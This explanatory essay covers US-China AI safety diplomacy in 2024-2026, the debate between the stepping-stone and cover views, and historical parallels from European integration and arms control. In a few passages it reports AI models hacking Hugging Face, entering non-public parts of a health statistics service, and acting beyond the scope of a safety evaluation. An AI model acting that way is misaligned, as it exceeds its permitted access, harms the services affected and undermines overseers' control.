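# Limited AI Safety Cooperation Between Rival Powers: A Step Towards Restraint or Cover for Racing?

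## What have rival powers agreed on AI safety, and what is in dispute?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and each government wants to be ahead of the other. Since 2024 their officials have talked about the dangers of AI, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up an official dialogue and a line for warning each other of serious incidents. Neither arrangement requires anyone to limit or slow AI development. People who study rival powers have long argued about what such limited agreements do. Some think officials who get used to discussing accidents will later find it easier to discuss limits. Others think the agreements let both governments look careful while they carry on as before.

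The same summit can support both readings. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating. Roytburg (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Xi's talk of human control let China's government appear as the responsible party, while President Donald Trump could claim that China shared his wish to leave the technology alone. These observations are compatible, since the analysts were guessing at what officials might do later and Roytburg was describing what the two leaders gained that week.

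The *stepping-stone view* is that narrow safety cooperation makes later restraint more likely. The *cover view* is that it protects or speeds up racing and makes restraint less likely. Both views depend on terms that people use loosely, so those terms need to be defined first.

### Four terms

*Narrow safety cooperation* means talks, notifications or agreements between rivals on particular AI dangers that leave each free to develop AI as fast as it likes. For example, American and Chinese officials might compare how they test models before release. Each side may learn something about testing, and neither has to cancel or delay a model.

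*Restraint* is an actual limit on what a state builds, trains or deploys, or on how fast it does so, such as a cap on the computing power used in any one training run. The closest recent cases are decisions by companies, which bind neither state. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also held back his company's development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

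*Racing* means developing AI faster, or with less care, than a state would choose if it had no rival. Speed alone doesn't prove racing, since a country might hurry for new medicines or economic growth. The rival must have influenced the decision, which is usually hard to see from outside. Trump made that influence fairly clear when he told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins," and played down the need to slow development, as ABC News reported.

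A *confidence-building measure* is a step, such as a hotline or advance notice, that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its forces. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, applies the term to the planned US-China line for AI incidents. She describes such measures as voluntary, non-binding and meant to lower the risk of unintended conflict between rivals. They are only one kind of narrow safety cooperation on AI. Another is comparing test methods, which could help both sides without either learning much about what the other is doing.

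### Geneva to Beijing, May 2024 to May 2026

In November 2023, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that their governments should hold official talks on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a modest result and noted that the leaders had left the form and substance of the talks unclear.

The first round of US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Diplomats from both sides attended, along with US National Security Council staff. The two governments issued separate accounts and no joint statement. In its account, the United States raised the misuse of AI, including by China. China used its own to object to American restrictions on its AI sector, which chiefly meant controls on advanced chips. Neither government announced a second round.

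Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and made the only commitment of this period that names a weapon. According to the American readout, which Lonergan quotes, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The commitment covers only that decision and does not limit how much AI either military may use in earlier steps, such as spotting a launch, judging whether the warning is real or recommending a response. It also gives neither country a way to check what the other has done.

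Biden left office in January 2025, and the next government talks on AI did not take place until September 2026, 28 months after Geneva.

Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, the first by an American president since 2017, revived the subject. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase both governments kept using all year. Officials from the two countries spoke about AI separately. Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, mentioned a planned dialogue, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed it on 19 May, as reported in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Guo spoke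 of promoting AI's development as well as improving its governance. He gave no date, agenda or list of participants. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* introduces a forum of specialists on the visit and refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

### The July incidents and the New York meeting

In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download. OpenAI has also said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise.

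Before the summer, the American and Chinese governments had spoken only of a dialogue. Plans for the talks surfaced in late July, and Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of the most advanced models to top the agenda, along with the protection of intellectual property, which is a commercial grievance. By September, the American side was proposing a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared that China was pulling ahead.

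Bessent put the proposal to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York, on the weekend before Xi's state visit. Lonergan quotes Bessent describing the purpose as "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the world's top two AI powers.

On 24 September China's Commerce Ministry called this meeting the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI, although they had already discussed AI in Geneva. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesman placed the talks "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", whose eighth round had just ended. So this was the first AI dialogue within the trade talks. The AI talks had moved from diplomats and security staff to the officials who also negotiate tariffs.

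Trump was less supportive of AI cooperation in public that week than his Treasury Secretary. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, hours before appearing with Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Xi then spoke of keeping AI development "always under human control". Roytburg concludes that the administration's public statements and private diplomacy did not fully match.

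### Two texts from Washington

Both governments published the results of the state visit on 25 and 26 September. The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese text came from the State Council, China's cabinet. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, which match almost clause for clause, with only small differences.

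| | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | risks and benefits "related to SI" | risks and benefits "related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line | a channel "for SI incidents" | a channel "for AI incidents" |

Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, whereas researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean only machines that outthink people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the new name. The Chinese text does not use it, and neither does the bulletin that the state news agency Xinhua published the same day, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The choice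 of word probably makes no practical difference, but the governments published different accounts of a point that the White House listed as agreed and that was about the easiest on the page to settle.

The difference between "by November" and "in November" could matter more, because only the first allows an earlier meeting. Both texts refer to the *next* exchange, which fits the Chinese ministry's claim that the New York meeting was the first.

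China also published a readout of the leaders' conversation, which contains more than the list of results. As Lonergan quotes it, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", which "must be kept under human control." She thinks this resembles the nuclear statement of 2024, but it does so only loosely, because the 2024 sentence was about one decision, the use of nuclear weapons, while the new one covers a whole technology without naming any decision.

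Neither text defines an incident. Within hours, Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear what would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. CBS News reported this alongside the AI channel, but as a separate item.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that the countries would go on competing and should have no illusions about their differences. China's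 public summary listed neither testing nor human judgment as an area of work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), so for now the agenda Bessent described is only an American expectation.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's English readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship.

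The state news agency's Chinese-language readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; 杨 and 王, 2026), is longer than the English version and includes a proposal by Trump, missing from the English, for closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". It uses "artificial intelligence" in Xi's sentence. Trump's term appears in a list of goods to trade, while Xi's appears in a warning about risk. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) describes the same contrast, with Trump warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips was still open when the leaders parted.

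The most substantial claim about Shenzhen came a day later, on American television. Back in the United States, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached an understanding on military AI, and he ranked it among the main achievements of the trip. The Reuters report that carries his words, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contains three versions of it:

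- humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first of these rules would cover even a single drone choosing a single target. The other two would cover that drone only if its strike was part of something "major", a word Bessent did not define. Such slips matter little in an interview, but lawyers drafting a treaty would spend months on them.

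The understanding rests on the spoken account of one official from one side, whereas the 2024 nuclear sentence appears in a government's published record. Neither Chinese readout mentions armed forces or weapons in connection with AI, though Xi's general phrase about human control could be stretched to cover military decisions, and the leaders may have discussed them.

In the same interview, Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

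### Did the November exchange happen, and does the channel work?

Neither is established as of 5 December 2026.

As of 17 November, two days before the leaders met, the governments had announced no separate date for the exchange, EconoTimes reported. Officials may have held it in Shenzhen, but this is unconfirmed. Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue, and the summary at the head of The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) refers to a new "Shenzhen dialogue". However, the Chinese readouts record no session of it, and the AI achievement Bessent described afterwards was the military understanding.

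Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) paraphrases Bessent as saying on 10 November that the two countries "are establishing" the channel, so it was apparently not yet in place. A week later, no public document specified who would staff it, what kind of event would call for a message or how the receiving government should respond. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack. The leaders are next scheduled to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

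### What the texts leave out

None of these documents limits how large a model either country may train, how many chips it may use or how quickly it may release what it builds. Lonergan says the dialogue and the channel are not arms control, because they would neither restrain AI innovation in either country nor change the balance of AI power between them. The closest thing to a limit is the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons, followed by Bessent's account of Shenzhen. Both concern how armed forces may use AI, not how countries develop it.

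The texts also do not provide for verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping an agreement. They do not give inspectors access to laboratories or data centres, or require either government to hand over records. They name no body to hear complaints and set no penalty for breaking a promise.

In the published wording, the governments agree to "establish" a channel but do not promise to use it, even to give a warning. If a Chinese or American model caused serious damage abroad and its government kept quiet, the government would not be breaking any commitment that either side has published.

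## Who supports limited AI safety deals, who opposes them, and why?

Supporters of the US-China warning channel want it even though they know neither government has promised to use it. Some see it as a first step toward broader cooperation, and others think even voluntary warnings might prevent an accident. Some critics expect safety talks to hold back their own country while its rival carries on, and others expect the talks to hold back neither country.

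### Small agreements first

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes starting with small agreements and building up to larger ones. He presented the plan by video to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026, at what was apparently the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). According to Roytburg, countries would begin with agreements that all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems for checking each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Amodei also wanted common standards for testing models (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*).

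Governments would give up little under a ban of this kind, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids the weapons themselves. They could also use the ban to practise checking compliance with a definite rule. But none of the three steps would by itself slow anyone's AI development. The United States and China have started with an alert channel instead of a new ban.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published earlier that month, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models become critically capable would greatly reduce the danger, because researchers could spend it studying today's models. He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach them much. He asks AI companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and then asks companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Last, he wants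 coordination with authoritarian governments, but only "to the extent this is possible". The essay is much vaguer about what China would have to accept than about the firm limits it proposes for democracies.

In November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the incident channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said the United States should pursue safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. He is a gradual builder who also wants his country to stay ahead.

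Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing also favours small steps, but for a different reason. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, expects governments to find it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack as AI systems become more autonomous. Xiao therefore proposes more expert dialogues, better communication about major incidents, joint discussion of testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber operations. Xiao expects these steps to reduce dangerous misunderstandings but does not promise that they will lead to limits on development. Xiao also asks Washington to stop viewing every part of AI governance as containment of China, a request that would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's position on export controls.

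The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, which Dylan Welch wrote during Xi's visit to Washington, states the stepping-stone view most plainly. Welch expected little from the summit but thought talks could lay the foundation for more serious coordination in later years. He points out that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had also acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation. Developers in both countries therefore have some experience of the problem their governments would discuss.

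Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, argues in *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024) that continuing to talk with China strengthens the people in Beijing who already worry about safety. This is another way talks might lead to limits. Some evidence suggests that concern about safety is growing in China, but it doesn't clearly support his argument. Monthly output of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI research cited in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). The two governments held no official AI talks in those months, so official diplomacy can't explain much of the rise, though unofficial meetings continued and may have helped.

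### Safety without trust

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, doubts that the United States and China can now make binding agreements with "real teeth". Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does. They would also share information that helps both, such as ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or escape its operator's control. Sheehan thinks American researchers have more experience with the technical work, and that Chinese regulators, who already require companies to register and test models, know more about running a system of rules.

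None of this depends on trust. If Chinese officials said they were testing for a certain danger, the Americans would not have to believe them. Sheehan argues that a long technical conversation often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, though he admits this doesn't guarantee that they will act.

Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus, so his argument could hold even if the stepping-stone view is wrong. A Chinese model that cannot escape its operators is safer for Americans whether or not a treaty follows. His argument is weakest in assuming that each government will act on safety for its own reasons. If competition stops them, better testing methods will not be enough. Sheehan partly answers this by arguing that leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume there are none and hurry as a result. He also accepts that the approach might not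 be enough.

Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, makes the same argument and predicts that visibility will stop suspicion from becoming "an excuse for reckless acceleration". But that depends on what becomes visible. An American official might not be reassured to learn, as she also reports, that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with any release over the past year.

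Both writers want to keep safety talks separate from bargaining over trade and chips. Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in exchange for looser export controls, because he thinks a half-hearted concession would not improve safety. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, agrees that trust is unnecessary but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about binding rules. She wants a pact with shared warning signs and brakes that the parties can enforce.

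### Talks about slowing down

Others think the governments should discuss the pace of development now. The best-known appeal is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies. It warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. Their number grew from 1,171 in July to more than 1,300 by September, by which time Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the statement.

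The statement calls for the means to slow AI development, but not for a slowdown. It says the world may need "the option to buy time", and a person could sign it while hoping that nobody ever uses that option. Some signatories go further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI calls for coordination to slow the race and writes that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". An international project to build tools for slowing development would still count as narrow safety cooperation, because every country could develop AI at full speed until governments agreed to use them.

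The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) turns the appeal into an agenda. Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz wrote it for the September talks, from which they expected no treaty. They wanted the American side to brief the Chinese on the Hugging Face attack and then ask outright whether China would consider ways of pacing development. They hoped for five results:

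- an emergency line for urgent safety concerns;
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration in favour of publishing research on controlling AI;
- a statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control.

The governments agreed to set up the line and hold another exchange. They did not publish a definition of the threat or say the exchange would cover pacing.

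Conner, Murphy and Fritz think China's leaders have a selfish reason to discuss limits on AI. An out-of-control AI system could cause enough chaos to threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the party probably thinks an American company under pressure from investors is more likely to produce one than a Chinese company is. This is a guess about what Chinese leaders believe, but it explains why a government might discuss limits without trusting its rival.

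Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also support limits on the basis of national self-interest. They argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, puts more weight on the terms of the deal. He argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States needs leverage, which he calls "the threat of throttling". Sheehan and Thorbecke, by contrast, want to keep economic competition out of the talks.

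### Fear of being the only one held back

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, doubts that the conditions for an agreement exist. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026), published three weeks before Amodei proposed the bioweapons ban, he says that both sides must first perceive the same danger and agree that it needs action. In his account, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 created this shared view of nuclear weapons, and a generation of agreements followed. China, however, seems to believe that it can manage the risks of AI without pausing development.

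Lewis expects shared fear to produce agreements, whereas supporters of the stepping-stone view hope that limited agreements will produce the understanding needed for larger ones. Both could be true at different stages, and the summer's incidents may have created some of that fear.

Lewis also warns that China might enter negotiations to hamper American progress. He cites talks on conventional weapons in which, he says, China carefully proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. He does not oppose agreements in general, and he thinks one without China would have limited value.

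Bessent put the worry more briefly on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress quotes the remark and notes a hopeful reading, that Chinese cooperation would remove his reason for not pausing. Less than two weeks later Bessent proposed the incident channel to China, apparently seeing no conflict because the channel does not require a pause. Borenstein and Peltz report that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also rejected a pause at the Security Council, saying that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development".

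The Chinese sceptics make nearly the same accusation as Lewis, but with the countries swapped. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster, CCTV, has voiced fears that Washington will use safety talks to hold back Chinese technology. She connects this with American blacklists and export controls, which Washington also justified on national security grounds. Pakistan, which belongs to the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

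A CCTV post from around the start of September set two conditions for talks. The two countries should distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States should show that any rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress replies that Washington has already partly met the second condition. The US government had kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, while Chinese models that anyone can download remained outside its review scheme. This is decent evidence against the claim that American safety rules exist only to hold China back. But it doesn't address the chip controls, which are a large part of why China is suspicious.

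Some American supporters of cooperation also give the Chinese sceptics reasons for doubt. Amodei says coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which is close to the offer Salib expects China to refuse. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), objects to his calling China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger", and says it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after that.

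Fear of too much restraint extends beyond people who distrust a particular government. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that international limits could concentrate power, centralise AI development, or give ground unwisely to authoritarian regimes.

### Fear that nobody slows down

Supporters of a halt also criticise small deals, but for doing too little. To someone who thinks continued AI development could kill everyone, a hotline between governments is far from enough. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, answers an essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to beat China to human-level AI. The post calls for urgent action to "indefinitely globally halt progress toward this technology".

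A limited deal might also make a halt less likely. A politician who has announced a hotline can claim to have dealt with the danger. If campaigners praise the hotline for tactical reasons, officials may think the campaigners accept continued development, and will seldom hear anyone ask for a halt. But a small deal can displace a halt only if governments would otherwise have considered one. In September 2026 the American government was rejecting even a pause, so that month's agreements probably displaced very little. They could do more harm later if a serious accident led to demands for limits and a government responded by pointing to the communication channel.

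Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. To supporters of a halt, this sounds like an argument for the racing they want to end. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious because Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf is criticizing industry self-regulation, but a similar doubt applies to diplomacy when the companies that profit from racing help design the limits.

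People can support cooperation and still think it has achieved little. In response to the Security Council meeting, Brakel's institute welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination, and added that the situation needed "practical solutions".

The cover view therefore attracts people with opposite fears. Lewis and Yuyuan Tantian worry that talks will restrain one country while the other uses them as cover for racing. Supporters of a halt worry that both countries will use them as cover. Lewis and Yuyuan Tantian have little to fear from the September texts so far, because the texts contain no limits on development, but supporters of a halt object to that absence. A binding limit might satisfy them and alarm Lewis and Yuyuan Tantian. Evidence for one complaint may even weaken the other, because if China did use the talks to slow American companies, the talks would have restrained at least some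 development.

| Position | Who holds it | What they expect from narrow cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build gradually | Amodei, Xiao | Practice at checking commitments; fewer accidents mistaken for attacks |
| Safety in parallel | Sheehan | Safer models in both countries, with or without a binding agreement |
| Discuss slowing now | Center for American Progress | A start on limits, if the talks deal with pace |
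| American security sceptics | Lewis | China may use talks to hamper the United States |
| Chinese sceptics | Yuyuan Tantian | The United States may use talks to contain China |
| Halt development | Supporters of a global halt | Racing continues, with less pressure to stop it |

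## Does technical cooperation spread into political restraint?

People who favour small AI agreements seldom explain how officials would get from a warning channel to a limit on development. Political scientists have studied a broader question since the 1940s: whether states that work together on technical tasks go on to cooperate on more political matters, a process they call *spillover*. Much of their evidence comes from Western Europe, where countries that had recently been at war pooled their coal and steel industries and then built a common market.

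### Why cooperation might spread

The scholar David Mitrany, who published *A Working Peace System* in 1943, expected governments to reject any plan for a world federation because it would ask them to hand over sovereignty all at once. He instead proposed *functionalism*, which would create a separate international body for each shared task, such as running railways or controlling disease, and give it only the powers that task required. He thought that as people came to depend on these bodies, their countries would have less reason to fight. *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (Rosenboim, 2013) connects functionalism to Mitrany's faith in private cooperation across borders and his belief that its practices could spread to public life.

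Mitrany's work is less helpful on disputes that experts cannot settle. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?* ("What remains of international functionalism?") argues that he relied too heavily on common needs and so implied that debates among experts could resolve political conflicts. Engineers from two countries can agree on the height of a dam, for example, without bringing the countries any closer to agreement on who owns the valley.

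In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community, the political scientist Ernst Haas tried to add the politics missing from Mitrany's theory. Mitrany had stressed changes in popular support, whereas Haas and his followers looked to elites, organised interests and international institutions with some influence of their own (Niemann and Schmitter 2009). Haas argued that cooperation spreads when a trade union, an industry or the staff of a common institution would gain from extending it and presses governments to do so. If nobody would gain, cooperation probably won't spread.

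Cooperation can spread in several ways, which often overlap. It spreads *functionally* when governments cannot finish one task without starting another. The coal and steel countries abolished tariffs on coal, but their railways still charged more to carry foreign coal, so they had to deal with freight rates too. It spreads *politically* when it creates new supporters. Germany's Social Democrats opposed the coal and steel plan at first and later backed further integration. It spreads through *learning* when experts who work together reach a shared understanding of the danger and persuade their governments of it. Most supporters of AI safety talks seem to have learning in mind, though Brakel's hope of strengthening people in Beijing who worry about AI is partly political.

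In *Obstinate or Obsolete?*, Hoffmann (1966) argued that spillover would stop when it reached the things governments care about most. A government that loses a bargain over farm prices can recover the loss in the next one, but it may not get another chance if it misjudges its security. It would therefore rather rely on itself than on partners it cannot control. National prestige is similarly hard to trade away.

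Hoffmann had a recent example in the European Commission's deliberate attempt at spillover in 1965. The Commission tied a deal on farm funding, which France wanted, to greater powers for European institutions, which President Charles de Gaulle opposed. De Gaulle responded by boycotting the Community's main meetings for about seven months.

Haas later conceded that he had underrated leaders like de Gaulle, and in the mid-1970s he declared his own theory obsolete. That may have been too harsh, since European integration sped up again in the 1980s and scholars returned to his work. Rosamond, in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, also argues that the theory is more dynamic than its critics describe. Still, even the revived theory explains economic integration better than military integration.

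### Coal, steel and a European army

In 1950, France proposed one European community to put coal and steel under a common authority and another to create a European army that included West German soldiers. The planner Jean Monnet helped design both. The same six countries signed the coal and steel treaty in 1951 and the defence treaty in 1952. The coal and steel authority opened in 1952, but the French National Assembly refused to approve the defence treaty in August 1954. West Germany joined NATO the next year with an army of its own.

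This comparison supports Hoffmann, since the same governments accepted shared control of an industry but failed to establish it for their armed forces. But it is a poor test of Haas, because France proposed the army two years before the coal and steel authority opened, so no officials had learned from working there and no industry had profited from it. The pressure for a European army came mainly from the United States, which wanted German troops to help defend Europe after the Korean War began.

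The years after 1954 are more informative, because they show extensive spillover in economic life but much less into defence. The six countries extended their cooperation to a common market and civilian nuclear power in 1957. A shared currency and border regime followed, but the European Union still has no common army.

China's Commerce Ministry places the AI talks under the trade consultations, and Haas's theory has a better record on trade than on security. But both governments also treat AI as a source of military power. Conditions in Europe were far more favourable to the spread of cooperation. The six were allies under American protection and began with an authority that could bind them, whereas the United States and China are each other's main rival and their dialogue has no such authority.

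### How missile experts came to agree

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is a harder test of the learning route because it limited weapons and its parties were enemies. It restricted the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) credits much of the treaty to an *epistemic community*, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how a problem works and what to do about it.

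In the late 1950s American strategists and scientists worked out that if each country could still strike back after being attacked, neither would gain by attacking first. A country that defended its cities against missiles would weaken its rival's ability to strike back, and the rival would probably build more missiles in response. Both would have spent heavily without becoming safer. Many military officers found this reasoning odd. Jerome Wiesner, who later became President John F. Kennedy's science adviser, was staff director of a study of American defences and came away convinced that no defence could really protect the population in a global nuclear war.

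Members of this network then took the argument to Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs, where two American scientists presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race in January 1964. A smaller Soviet-American study group also met for ten years from 1965. Adler argues that the American government based its negotiations on the experts' ideas, and that the ideas also spread to the Soviet Union.

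The timing fits this account only loosely. In the early 1960s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, saw no interest in technical arms control among Soviet military planners. Another observer noticed some change after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, so fear may have influenced Soviet thinking as much as the conferences did. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still rejecting the American case against missile defences.

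Adler lists other reasons the Soviets signed. Soviet leaders thought the Americans were well ahead in technology, and they wanted recognition as equals, better relations with the West and money for the civilian economy. A government could sign for all of these reasons without accepting the theory. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds similarly mixed motives among the treaty's makers and supporters, who used it to pursue disarmament, stability and national advantage together.

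The experts probably influenced what the treaty limited. Leaders who wanted savings or prestige could have chosen many kinds of limit, and leaving one's own cities open to attack is not an obvious choice. There is less reason to think that the experts made leaders want an agreement, and later arms control did not keep to their ideas. Thomas Schelling, a founder of arms control theory, thought the 1972 agreements fitted his view of arms control well, but by 1985 he was complaining that it had "gone off the tracks", according to James Cameron, a historian at King's College London.

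### Twenty years of seismology

Nuclear testing is a clearer case, because scientists solved much of the technical problem decades before governments agreed to a ban. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva to decide whether they could detect secret tests. Tests in the air and at sea were fairly easy to detect. Underground tests were difficult because their tremors resemble those of earthquakes, and the experts had data from only one fully contained underground explosion.

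Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe how the experts argued over the number of monitoring stations. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations, while the Soviet side proposed 100 to 110. The experts settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 land stations, which would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. They did not agree on who could order an inspection of the remaining suspicious events. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, found that the scientists split along national lines even over instruments, theories and how to interpret data.

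This dispute was partly scientific, but the scientists also had to judge how much uncertainty was acceptable, which Richards and Zavales point out is a political question. A seismologist can estimate the chance of missing a small explosion but has no special authority to say whether a country should accept that risk.

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, partly because governments thought seismology was not good enough to police a ban. By the late 1960s seismologists had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. Yet six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over about three decades, roughly one a week. If poor detection had been the main obstacle, a ban should have come much sooner. Opponents of a ban still had a technical argument, because explosions below one kiloton remained hard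 to detect, especially if the tester muffled them.

Governments had also paid for much of this progress for competitive reasons, and the knowledge that later supported a ban came partly from spying on rivals. Richards and Zavales say that the United States and the Soviet Union expanded their research around 1960 partly because each needed to learn about foreign tests.

The Group of Scientific Experts began during this long gap between having the science and having a ban. Console (2025), one of its Italian members, recounts its history in *The GSE Story*. After a meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional conferences would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a continuing group with a mandate from governments. The disarmament conference in Geneva created one in July 1976, with members from both sides of the Cold War.

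The experts agreed on what each station should measure and how to record and send it. In the 1970s they planned to exchange short bulletins by telex. They tested a basic exchange in 1984 and a larger one in 1991. The larger test added full recordings of ground motion and used experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. A third test began in January 1995, and more than 50 countries joined. The experts practised mainly on natural earthquakes, so they could test the system without needing any country to explode a bomb or reveal its design.

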